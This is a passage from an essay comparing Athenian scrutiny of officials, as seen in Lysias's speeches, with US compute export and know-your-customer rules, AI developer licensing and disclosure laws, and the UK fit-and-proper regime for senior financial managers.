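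The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule in January 2024. It built on an order Donald Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers to hide. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended that effort to foreign customers training powerful models. The rule would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and to identify its beneficial owners. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

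The identity checks had no minimum size, so a foreigner renting one small server would have gone through them. A provider could have sought an exemption by running a programme to detect and deter abuse. The department took comments until April 2024 but appears never to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that was part of the legal basis for the reports about AI training. The proposal would have applied to data centres inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule seems to leave out.

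BIS meanwhile tried approving the data centres themselves. From October 2024, an operator abroad could apply to become a "validated end-user", and exporters could then ship chips to it without applying for a licence each time. *Export license exception expanded*, a note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes this as a way for data centres to meet strict requirements "up front". Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade news service, reported that BIS might ask applicants for detailed information about their customers and security, and that the host country's government would also have to give assurances. BIS would have examined the chips' owner in some depth, but would have relied on that owner for information about who was renting them.

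The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, was far more ambitious. It set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. It also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced models whose developers keep them private. Small orders were exempt up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s, unless the recipient was headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. That limit is more than twice the size of an order that now counts as significant for a Chinese customer.

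Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster points out that during those 18 months companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, because some parts restated older BIS guidance.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls on selling chips to China and attached a know-your-customer condition. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters have to give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China,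 Russia, Iran and five other places, including companies whose ultimate parent is there. They also have to verify know-your-customer checks, physical security and limits on moving model weights.

The November rule adopted Egan and Heim's idea of checking ownership above a threshold, but not their early-warning system. A cloud company that rents 50,000 chips to a British or American start-up has nothing to report under section 744.24. BIS learns about a training run mainly when someone applies for a licence, and the suppliers of most frontier developers have no reason to apply for one to serve those developers.

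### Privacy and cost

The main privacy objection to the 2024 proposal is that a company cannot identify its foreign customers without checking everyone. An American with a small website would have had to prove he was American, and his cloud provider would have held more personal data that criminals could steal. Skilled hackers, the intended targets of the checks, could have used stolen identities. A threshold of 760 H100s answers most of this, since it exempts people with small websites. The customers above it are nearly all companies, and the supplier would probably want to know who they were before signing such a large contract, even without a rule.

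But companies have secrets too, since the size and timing of a training run can reveal a developer's plans, and the cloud provider may be a competitor that develops its own models. Egan and Heim replied that billing records are enough, so providers do not need to see a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues (2024) further argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider can often tell large-scale training from other work using technical data such as how the chips are connected and used.

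That reply works less well for the November rule because it exempts commercial recommender systems. The bill for a recommender system may look identical to the bill for training a language model, so the provider must either believe the customer or find out more about what it is running. The broad meaning of "knowledge" makes it risky to believe an implausible explanation. The exemption therefore gives providers a reason to look more closely at harmless businesses, even though it spares those businesses from needing a licence.

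Cost is a small obstacle to checks at this scale. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s for 90 days costs about $4.1 million. A provider could investigate the customer's ownership for $20,000, about half a per cent of the contract. The same investigation would make no sense for a customer who spends $50 a month, which is why the lack of a minimum in the 2024 proposal mattered so much.

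The larger costs of the November rule are likely to come from lost business and from separating one group of customers from another. A small cloud company with three data centres can't spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of contracts, as a big one can. Customers who object to the checks could also go elsewhere. Under the 2024 proposal, they could have used any foreign cloud company that was not reselling an American service. The November rule applies to chips covered by US export controls, whoever owns the data centre, so it covers a Malaysian company's data centre as well as an American company's data centre in Malaysia. Customers can still avoid the rule by using other chips, which will become easier as those chips improve.

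### Licensing proposals for AI developers

The rules so far apply to people who sell or rent out computing power. Several proposals would have checked developers instead. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to take the licence away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models.

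In April 2024, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a framework for checking both AI developers and compute buyers. Companies selling or renting out large amounts of computing hardware would have had to make sure customers were "known and vetted", with particular attention to foreigners. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training a frontier model and get a licence before releasing it. Congress did not enact any of these plans.

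Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) as one way to ensure that developers met safety standards. The argument for it is that a government which can only fine a developer after a disaster may act too late. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that falling training costs would soon let people without licences build the same models, and that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few firms. Supporters can limit this concentration by licensing only the largest training runs, which few companies can afford anyway. The falling cost of training is harder to address, because a fixed threshold would cover more and more developers, while a rising one would exempt models that the government had considered dangerous a few years earlier.

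Even these proposals had little to do with a developer's character or background. Blumenthal and Hawley would have made a licence depend on requirements such as risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting. A company owned by unsavoury people could presumably have qualified if its procedures were good enough.

### Duties to disclose and notify

The laws that legislatures did pass require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within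 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Amendments made New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similar to California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The amended act also calls for large developers to file a statement with a new state office about who they are and who owns them. This is a kind of identity check, but the act doesn't set a standard that the owners have to meet.

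In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once training its model has used more than 10^25 operations, or once it knows that training will. Companies usually plan their computing budgets well ahead, so a developer may have to give notice before training is complete. It does not have to wait for an answer. The developer must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer based outside the Union must also appoint a representative there as a contact for the authorities. The Commission can fine a developer and require it to restrict or withdraw a model, but these powers concern the developer's conduct and the model's capabilities.

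A company controlled by a convicted fraudster could train a model under any of these laws, because none of them gives officials grounds to refuse it over the fraud. The company would have to publish its safety plans in California if it was large enough, disclose its owners in New York from January, and notify the European Commission if it wanted to sell the model in Europe.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, unlike the BIS rule.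 Unlike a licensing scheme, it would let nobody qualify to build the forbidden systems, however trustworthy they were.

### Whether any law tests who may train

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a developer to show that it is a fit person to train a frontier model. The American and European laws regulate how developers behave and what they disclose. China requires companies to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before they offer certain generative AI services to the public, but not before they train the model.

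Governments restrict who can obtain what is needed to train AI models. Sanctions and export blacklists can cut off a named company, whatever it wants the chips for. Section 744.24 is closer to a test of who may train, because BIS says the aim is to make it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced models. But it would not stop a Chinese company from training a model at home on Chinese chips, and an American company with a record of ignoring safety rules can still rent as many chips as it can pay for.

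## Descent, duties and character compared with ownership, compliance and fitness

An Athenian candidate's parents correspond roughly to a company's owners, and his taxes and military service to its record of compliance. AI regulation has no counterpart to the invitation for anyone to accuse him. British financial regulators come closest, since they consider whether senior managers are honest, competent and financially sound before approving them.

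| | Athenian official | Compute buyer or AI developer | Senior manager in UK finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two citizen parents | Headquarters of the company and its ultimate parent; share held by blacklisted companies (suspended) | No test |
| Proof | Witnesses from family, deme and cult | Company documents, registers, the customer's own answers | Criminal record checks, references from employers |
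| Duties | Taxes, campaigns, care of parents | Export and safety rules; serious export breaches can lead to blacklisting | Past breaches count against a candidate |
| Character | Whatever an accuser raised | No test | Honesty, integrity and reputation |
| Ability | No test | No test | Competence and capability |
| Money | Property class, ignored by Aristotle's time | No test | Financial soundness |

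### Parents and parent companies

The Entity List is BIS's blacklist of foreign companies and other bodies. BIS adds a company when specific facts give it reason to believe that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company some or all of the items that US export rules cover.

Until September 2025, a listing by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered a company's branches but not a legally separate subsidiary, unless BIS had listed it too. A blacklisted company could therefore set up a new firm and keep buying until BIS found and listed it. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies hold at least 50 per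 cent, directly or indirectly. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's sanctions so that suppliers could use checks they should already have been making.

BIS adds together the stakes of listed owners. In its example, two listed companies, A and B, own 35 and 15 per cent of Company C. Their combined stake is 50 per cent, so C comes under the stricter of its owners' restrictions. If C owns half of Company D, D comes under the restrictions too, although A and B's combined economic interest in D is only a quarter. The same would apply to a company half-owned by D, in which A and B's combined interest would be an eighth.

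A company would fall just outside the automatic rule if a listed company owned 49 per cent of its shares and had the power to choose its directors. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag that calls for further inquiry, and it can still list such a company individually. It also invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

Athenian descent was recursive in much the same way. A citizen was the child of two citizens, who were themselves the children of citizens. Such a rule needs a starting point. BIS starts from its list, while the Athenians used a date, because they had let the two-parent rule lapse during their long war with Sparta and restored it in 403 BC. Euxitheos, whom the deme of Halimous had voted out, relied on that date in Demosthenes's *Against Eubulides*. He told the jury that his father was born before the archonship of Eucleides, which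 began in 403, and so would have needed only one Athenian parent.

An Athenian could not change his descent, but a listed company can cut its stake in a subsidiary from 50 per cent to 49 by selling shares. The Affiliates Rule also lets a subsidiary ask for an exemption if it poses no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owner, whereas an Athenian with a foreign mother could not avoid the descent rule by showing that he was harmless.

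The Affiliates Rule is stricter on suppliers than the data-centre rule of November 2026, which depends on what a supplier knew. Under the Affiliates Rule, suppliers must find out who owns a customer, and BIS can hold them liable even for an honest mistake. If a supplier knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot work out how much, it must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping.

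The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. It was due to return automatically the next day, but shortly before then BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return until 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese trade press, links the delay to the trade truce. If that is right, the government changed the eligibility of a class of companies without learning anything new about them.

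BIS had expected to receive 245 fewer licence applications in the first year of the suspension. That is a small number for a rule that covers so many companies, perhaps because most suppliers would rather turn away a doubtful customer than apply for a licence.

The suspension matters less for large compute orders from China, because the headquarters test in section 744.24 applies to a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company whether or not BIS has blacklisted the parent. It leaves a gap elsewhere, because a legally distinct subsidiary of a blacklisted Dubai company could rent chips from a data centre in Norway without falling under either test.

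### Witnesses and registers

Euxitheos had to prove his descent without a birth certificate. He called his father's surviving relatives as witnesses and produced sworn statements from others. He then called members of his phratry (a hereditary brotherhood), his genos (a smaller kin group with its own cults) and his deme. His father had buried Euxitheos's four dead brothers in the tomb that the genos shared, and nobody had objected. Euxitheos argued that no one would have let strangers into a family tomb.

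These groups had reasons to keep outsiders away, since members shared sacrifices, burial places and sometimes property. Euxitheos argued that one or two witnesses might have taken bribes, but that his father had been too poor to bribe so many. The argument is good, but the groups were less independent than he implied. A cousin might also belong to the same phratry and deme, and would have had the same motive to lie in each.

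Euxitheos also pointed out that he and his father had both passed the scrutiny and held office. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the earlier examiners had presumably relied on the same relatives and neighbours.

His account of the vote in Halimous shows how a local check could go wrong. Euxitheos had once given evidence against Eubulides, the official in charge. According to Euxitheos, Eubulides used up most of the day on speeches and resolutions, so voting started late. Seventy-three men had taken the oath, but by the time Euxitheos's name was called, about sixtieth, it was dark and most of the older members had left for their farms, some six kilometres from the city. Euxitheos asked for a postponement until the next day, when the deme had to meet anyway to vote on more than twenty other men, but Eubulides refused. No more than thirty voters were still there, yet the officials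 counted more than sixty ballots, because, he says, Eubulides had handed his friends two or three each.

Euxitheos claimed that Eubulides's father, while head of the deme, had announced that the register was lost and used the resulting review to extort money. The deme expelled ten men in that review, he said, and the courts restored nine. He added that Eubulides's circle had enrolled two foreigners, Anaximenes and Nicostratus, for a bribe that gave each man who shared it five drachmas, a few days' wages. In the latest review, he said, the deme had expelled some men while keeping their full brothers, which cannot have been right, since full brothers have the same descent.

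All this comes from one side of a lawsuit whose verdict is unknown. Euxitheos had no friendly witness to the stuffed ballot box, and had to call the men he was accusing to confirm statements he had written for them. He had made enemies as head of the deme by collecting overdue rents, so they may have had a grudge, or he may have been a poor administrator looking for an excuse. *The Family of Euxitheus (Demosthenes LVII)* (1980) points out that he faced enslavement if he lost, which might suggest he was confident in his case. His story about the nine restored men is probably more reliable than the one about the ballots, because older members of the deme could have contradicted it.

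Eubulides knew the men on his list and may have had reasons to lie about them. A modern company registrar usually has no reason to lie, but doesn't know the owners and in many places records whatever the company files.

The United States has largely given up on a national register of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies that register to do business there must still report, though they need not report American owners. The public cannot search the reports. A data centre operator in Malaysia will therefore generally have to ask a Delaware company who owns it.

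EU countries have to keep central registers of beneficial owners. A 2018 directive opened them to the public, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to authorities, businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, such as banks, and people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists who investigate financial crime. Member states had until July 2026 to put most of the access rules into national law. A compute provider checking a customer for export controls does not obviously qualify, since the directive is about money laundering. The registers also generally record only people who own at least about a quarter of a company, so five investors with 20 per cent each might not appear as owners.

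BIS accepts that ownership data are poor in some countries and refers suppliers to commercial screening services, though these rely partly on the same records. A provider could borrow from Athens by comparing records that are kept accurate for different reasons, such as tax filings, bank records, audited accounts and the lease on the head office. A shell company can produce one convincing certificate fairly easily, but it would find it harder to fake several years of consistent records from unconnected institutions.

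Euxitheos could take his case to jurors from outside his deme. The Affiliates Rule contains a limited version of this. If a supplier applies for a licence because it cannot establish who owns a customer, and BIS finds that listed companies own less than half of that customer, BIS returns the application and notes that no licence is needed. But the customer cannot force the supplier to apply.

### Duties and new entrants

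The questions about taxes and campaigns concerned duties that a candidate already owed to the city examining him. For a company that wants American chips, the closest equivalent is obeying export controls, because those controls still apply to the chips abroad. Safety reporting is less similar, because a developer in Kuala Lumpur with no customers in California has no duty to report incidents there. Its lack of reports is therefore not evidence of how careful it is.

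Even when a developer has to report, a clean record could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the developer kept quiet. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the thresholds in the EU's rules for large models, and in the American reporting order that Trump revoked in 2025, both relied on developers' own figures for the computing power they had used, with no independent technical way to check them. A regulator judging a developer's past compliance would therefore rely partly on the developer's own account.

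Security is easier to examine before a company has a track record. An outside specialist can try to break into its systems and steal a test file before the company has trained anything.

A new entrant would otherwise have little record to examine. A young Athenian had at least twelve years between his enrolment and his first chance to join the Council, and in that time the city might call him up or his neighbours might see him neglect his parents. The magistrate also asked only about the campaigns required of him, so a man who was never called up had not failed in his duty. A start-up founded last month could pass a similar test, but passing would reveal very little about its character.

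That would also make it easy to escape a bad record. A company that had broken export rules could close, and its owners could open another under a new name. Regulators would have to track the people as well as the company, and decide how long an old offence should count. In Athens, liability could pass to the next generation. A son could inherit his father's debt to the state and lose his civic rights until he paid it. Euxitheos accepted that children should answer for charges brought against a parent while the parent was alive, but he complained that nobody had questioned his father's citizenship until after his father's death.

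The Affiliates Rule passes on liability in a similar way, since BIS lists a parent company for its conduct and the restrictions then reach subsidiaries that may have done nothing wrong. Passing on liability is easier to defend for a subsidiary than for a son, because an owner can often direct how a subsidiary uses its chips. It is harder to defend when the owner has a large stake but no say in how the company operates.

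### The fit-and-proper test

Since 2016 British banks have needed approval from regulators before appointing people to certain senior posts, and the regime later spread to most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates conduct, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. The firm must first satisfy itself that its candidate is fit and proper, and the regulator then makes its own judgement.

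The FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026) lists three criteria: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The FCA kept all three in the September 2026 version of *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*. Firms should look for criminal convictions where they can and contact previous employers. A conviction does not automatically disqualify anyone. The FCA considers how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened, whether it is relevant to the job and whether the person has reformed.

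The FCA considers it impossible to list everything that might be relevant, so its test is open-ended. The Athenian hearing was also open-ended after the magistrate had invited accusations. But the FCA has to weigh how relevant and important a matter is to the post, and no known Athenian rule required jurors to do this.

Few candidates fail. The FCA approved 6,252 of 6,780 applications for senior managers in 2024/25, or 92 per cent, according to *Theme 1*, its page of performance figures. Across all its application types, most unsuccessful applications were withdrawn rather than refused. The Bank of England (2021) reported that the PRA had received 6,323 applications between March 2016 and March 2021 and refused none, because it had "never been put in a position where it has had to do so".

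These figures could come from a strict test or a lax one. Firms may drop weak candidates before applying, or withdraw them once the regulator starts asking awkward questions. Nearly everyone may also pass because the test is easy. To tell which explanation is right, we would need data on why firms withdrew candidates and how approved managers later behaved. The FCA reports that withdrawals fell to 389 in 2025/26, from 809 two years earlier, and attributes the fall to better-prepared applicants. But these totals cover all kinds of application, including those from new firms, so they don't show what happened to applications for senior managers.

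The FCA approves new firms less often than managers. In 2024/25 it approved 62 per cent of new firms' applications (1,109 of 1,784). An AI regulator that copied the test for individuals but not the one for firms would therefore be using the test that turns away fewer applicants.

Britain is now relaxing the regime. Under the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), firms can rely on a criminal record check for six months instead of three, and need no new check when a senior manager moves within the same group. A stand-in for a senior manager used to need approval within 12 weeks. Since April 2026 the firm has only had to apply within 12 weeks, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides. Regulators have three months to decide, so an unapproved person could run part of a bank for almost half a year, whereas an Athenian official could not begin his term until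 he had passed his scrutiny.

The government plans to go further. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), its response to a consultation, would let regulators choose posts for which a firm could assess its own candidate and simply notify them. A minority of respondents objected that this would lose the regulator's objectivity and that a firm might appoint someone unsuitable under pressure from its head office. *SMCR+ View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes draft provisions under which these managers would remain subject to the rest of the regime. The proposals would also cut the regulators' deadline for deciding applications to two months. The FCA already met that deadline for 94.7 per cent of applications in its latest published quarterly figures, so slow approvals are a rather weak argument for abolishing some of them.

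### The character of a company

Athenians examined men one at a time, even those who would serve on the same board, but a large compute customer is nearly always a company. UK regulators deal with companies by applying the fit-and-proper test to whoever holds particular posts, such as chief executive, and requiring a new assessment when someone else takes over. Firms must also keep assessing managers after approval, based on the work they actually do.

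A check on an AI developer would obviously cover the chief executive and directors. The people who decide whether a model is safe to release and who protect its weights from theft may matter just as much. A controlling shareholder might have none of these jobs and still be able to dismiss everyone who does. Ansari notes that know-your-customer proposals for compute already cover the customer's beneficial owners and key personnel, as well as its stated purpose. But identifying the owners and personnel is much easier than judging whether they are fit to train a frontier model.

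Bank regulators can learn what to look for from a long history of fraud and mismanagement. A fraud conviction is reasonable evidence that someone might lie to a regulator, but much weaker evidence of whether he would delay a profitable model because an engineer had found a problem. Few people have faced that choice often enough to have a record. An AI regulator could probably assess competence and past honesty, but it would have trouble defending a refusal based on how it expected someone to behave under commercial pressure.

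### The objection to exclusion by origin

Foreigners who lived in Athens paid a special tax and served in its army. They could have answered the questions about taxes and campaigns as well as any citizen, but they could not hold office. Neither could slaves or women, whatever they had done. Euxitheos could be a citizen only if his mother was of Athenian birth, yet that birth gave her no right to vote or hold office. The Assembly sometimes made a foreigner a citizen for services to the city, but even then he could not become an archon.

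The objection to nationality tests is that they repeat this fault. A careful company in Shenzhen needs a licence for computing power that a reckless one in Texas can rent without one. The rule may also harm companies it does not cover, because a nervous supplier could turn away a start-up with one Chinese investor, or merely a founder with a Chinese name.

Defenders can reply that the location of a company's headquarters is a proxy for legal reach and state control. The Bureau of Industry and Security worries that large amounts of computing power could help foreign armed forces and intelligence services with weapons, espionage and disinformation. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a company there might have to hand over a model even if its managers had behaved well.

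Legal reach explains only part of the rule. American courts can more easily obtain documents from a company headquartered in the United States, which may be why BIS exempts such companies from the licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion. But a company in a country that isn't under an arms embargo can also be beyond the reach of American courts if its government won't cooperate, and a Chinese company with large American assets could lose them in an American court.

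State control explains China's place on the list better than it explains the list as a whole. Group D:5 also includes Haiti and Lebanon, whose governments are in no position to direct a frontier AI developer. They are listed because of arms embargoes unrelated to computing. A headquarters test can also miss companies that a government still has power over. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would review the deal.

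Descent was also a poor sign of loyalty in Athens. The Thirty, the oligarchs who took over the city in 404 BC, were citizens, while many resident foreigners fought to restore the democracy. The Athenians could answer that they required citizen descent because office belonged to citizens, not because descent was a sign of anything else. BIS cannot defend its headquarters test this way, because it justifies the rule by the danger of what covered companies might do with the chips.

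The moral side of the objection is weaker for compute. A foreigner in Athens lived his whole life under officials he could not join or choose, which is far worse than a company having to apply for a licence to rent 800 chips. The company may get the licence, and it can also move or find new owners. The practical side is harder to dismiss, because a test that includes Lebanon but can miss a company run largely from Beijing measures state control poorly. BIS could improve the test by asking where a customer's senior staff and main operations are, as well as its head office. It could also offer lasting exemptions to companies that show no embargoed government has power over them, much as the Affiliates Rule would for low-risk subsidiaries.

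## How the Athenian check was used in surviving court cases

The official questions did not cover a candidate's loyalty to the democracy, but most of what survives from the hearings is about loyalty. Lysias wrote all four surviving speeches from challenges to officials, two for accusers and two for candidates, and fragments of two more remain. W. R. M. Lamb translated the four for a 1930 edition.

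### The war and the Amnesty

In 404 BC Athens surrendered to Sparta, and thirty men took over the city with Spartan support. Officially they were a commission to draft a constitution, a device that *Justice under Athenian Oligarchies* notes oligarchs had also used in 411. The Thirty executed about 1,500 people, limited full rights to 3,000 chosen men and drove most other citizens out of the town. Exiles led by the general Thrasybulus seized the border fort of Phyle and then the port of Piraeus, and in 403 the democracy returned. Under the Amnesty, citizens swore not to "remember wrongs". They could still prosecute the Thirty and a few of their officials, but hardly anyone else. The known terms do not mention scrutinies, so it was unclear whether a man's record under the Thirty could count against him when he was chosen by lot for an office.

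### Philon, who joined neither side

Philon was chosen by lot for the Council soon after the war, between 403 and 401 BC according to *Lysias 12 and Lysias 31*, a modern study of two of the speeches. His accuser sat on the outgoing Council, which would decide the case, so he was addressing his own colleagues. In Lysias's *Against Philon, On his Scrutiny*, the accuser tells them that his oath as a councillor obliges him to expose anyone he knows to be unsuitable. Todd notes that no other source mentions such a clause in the oath, and the accuser may have been stretching a general promise to give the city good advice.

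The main charge was that Philon had stayed out of the war. The Thirty had expelled him from the town. When the exiles reached Piraeus and other citizens went to help them, he moved with his belongings across the border to Oropus, where he paid the tax on foreigners and lived under a patron's protection. The accuser called witnesses to this. He also called Diotimus of Acharnae, who had helped to arm men with donated money, to show that Philon had not contributed. He alleged that Philon had robbed elderly citizens in the countryside of their food and supplies. He also alleged that Philon's mother had given three minas (300 drachmas) to a man outside the family to make sure that someone would bury her, and he called that man as a witness.

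Only the story about Philon's mother clearly relates to an official question, the one about how a candidate treated his parents. Todd suggests that the accuser may also have wanted the councillors to see Philon's absence as a failure to serve on campaign, and his not giving money as a failure to pay taxes. But the exiles had no legal authority to call him up or tax him.

Philon apparently planned to reply that no law had required him to be there. The accuser could speak only once, so he answered this in advance, arguing that the crime was so grave that no lawgiver had imagined it. This was awkward, because he was asking the Council to reject a man for something that he more or less admitted was legal. His argument also suggests that the Athenians were no longer applying a law that Aristotle credits to Solon, which took away the citizen rights of anyone who joined neither side in a civil war.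 If they had been, the accuser could have had the clerk read it out instead of explaining why no such law existed.

He proposed to fill the gap with a new qualification, that councillors should be citizens who also "have their hearts set upon" their citizenship. He compared Philon with resident foreigners whom the city had honoured for supporting the democracy when they had no duty to do so. The Council's decision is unknown.

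### Mantitheos and the two lists

Mantitheos had also drawn an office by lot, probably a seat on the Council. He mentions a campaign of 394 BC, so his hearing took place at least nine years after the war. His accusers said he had served in the Thirty's cavalry, and his name was on the cavalry register.

In Lysias's *Before the Council*, Mantitheos says that his father sent him to the court of Satyrus, a ruler on the Black Sea, before Athens lost its fleet in 405, and that he came home only five days before the exiles marched from Phyle to Piraeus. He dismisses the register as childish evidence because it omits many men who admit they served and includes some who were overseas.

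Mantitheos then pointed to a more reliable list, which the tribal officers had compiled after the war and which did not include him. The Athenians had voted to recover the equipment allowances that cavalrymen had received, and ordered the officers of each tribe to report who had served. An officer who failed to report a recipient had to bear the loss himself. Mantitheos argued that anyone could have his name removed from the register, but the officers had a financial reason not to leave even a friend off their list.

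This is the best reasoning about evidence in the four speeches, though it does not quite clear Mantitheos. Names were easy to remove from the register, but that does not explain how his came to be on it. A man who joined late and never drew an allowance would also have been missing from the officers' list. Even by his own dates, he was in the city for the last days of the Thirty's rule and the fighting that followed.

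Mantitheos also argued that cavalry service alone should not disqualify him. He said that if he had served, he would have admitted it and still asked the Council to approve him, provided he had harmed no citizen. He added that many former cavalrymen were already councillors and that the people had elected others as generals.

He spent much of the speech on the rest of his life. He had given his two sisters dowries of thirty minas each, and he claimed that the young men who drank and played dice all disliked him. For the campaign to Haliartus in 395, he asked to leave the cavalry and fight on foot because everyone thought the infantry would be in more danger, and the officer Orthobulus confirmed this. At Corinth he fought in the front rank and left the field later than "the fine fellow of Steiria", who was probably Thrasybulus, the leader of the exiles. His military service was relevant to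 an official question, though nobody seems to have accused him of avoiding it. He told the Council he had taken these risks partly so that people would think well of him if anyone ever prosecuted him unjustly. As with Philon, the outcome is unknown.

### The man who stayed in the town

Todd reports that most scholars think the speaker of Lysias's *Defense Against a Charge of Subverting the Democracy* was defending himself at a scrutiny before a court, because he mentions no specific charge or penalty. The title, which comes from the manuscripts, suggests a criminal trial instead. The speaker does not give his name or the office he had obtained.

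The accused had stayed in the town under the Thirty. This was not an offence, but his accusers had apparently described the regime's crimes at length as though he had committed them. He replied that if they could have convicted him of any wrong of his own, they would not have needed to talk about the Thirty.

The speaker said he had held no office under the oligarchy, arrested nobody and not grown rich from other people's losses. He challenged anyone who knew better to come forward. This was probably all he could do, since it is hard to find witnesses to something that did not happen, and he called none in the surviving text. He also said that he had served the democracy by paying for a warship five times and fighting in four sea battles, and that he had spent more than the city required so that he could defend himself better if he ever got into trouble.

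He argued that nobody is an oligarch or a democrat by nature and that men support whichever constitution benefits them, so jurors should ask what a candidate stood to gain from a revolution. Someone who had lost his rights or his property under the democracy was a more likely traitor than someone who had done well under it. This would test motive, but not very reliably, because he himself names politicians who had changed sides from fear of punishment. He also drew a more persuasive conclusion, that if the democracy turned away harmless men, it would give them a reason to want it gone.

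He described his accusers as professional informers who preferred innocent victims because they could get the most money out of them. The charge is self-serving, and he offered no proof. He also repeatedly told the jurors to keep their oaths, and said that the most respected men of the Piraeus side were giving the same advice.

### Leodamas and Evandros

In 382 BC a man named Leodamas was due to become archon, but the Council rejected him at his scrutiny after the politician Thrasybulus of Collytus (not the leader of the exiles) accused him. Evandros then came forward for the same post, and Thrasybulus was going to speak in his support. Evandros's accuser was a friend of Leodamas.

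The accuser in Lysias's *On the Scrutiny of Evandros* said that Evandros had served in the cavalry and on the Council under the Thirty and had also committed crimes against the people. He referred to testimony that Evandros had blood on his hands, but any details were presumably in the opening of the speech, which is lost. He expected Evandros to talk about his family's generosity to the city and his own quiet life, and replied that Evandros was behaving well now only because the democracy gave him no opportunity to do otherwise.

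He also argued that an archon needed a stricter scrutiny than a councillor, because an archon held his post alone and then sat for life on the Areopagus, a court of former archons that tried murder cases. A councillor served for a year as one of 500, and his colleagues could restrain him.

Evandros's hearing took place on the second-to-last day of the year. No court could sit on the last day, so there was no time for the second hearing that archons needed. The accuser expected Evandros's side to say that it was too late to find anyone else and that the city's ancestral sacrifices would not take place without him. The accuser answered that the King and the other archons could perform them, as they had before. He also suggested that Evandros had arranged the delay with the help of the outgoing officials. There is no way to check that claim, but the delay would have put pressure on the Council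 whoever was responsible, because rejecting Evandros meant beginning the year without an archon.

Towards the end of Lysias's speech, the accuser attacks Thrasybulus, alleging that he took money to stir up a revolution in Boeotia, surrendered Athenian ships and extorted thirty minas from prisoners of war. None of these allegations concerns Evandros. The accuser compares his own family's record with Thrasybulus's and tells the councillors to decide which of the two men to believe.

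Evandros apparently won, since the later historian Diodorus names him as archon for that year. His case came 21 years after the Amnesty. The youngest men eligible for the Council in 382 had been about nine when the Thirty fell.

The accuser also told the Council that it would reject a candidate listed in the Thirty's cavalry "even without an accuser". Mantitheos had told an earlier Council that many such men were already members of the Council. Lysias wrote both speeches. Opinion may have hardened between the two cases, but it is at least as likely that each client said what suited his case.

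### Theramenes, Aristogeiton and Demosthenes

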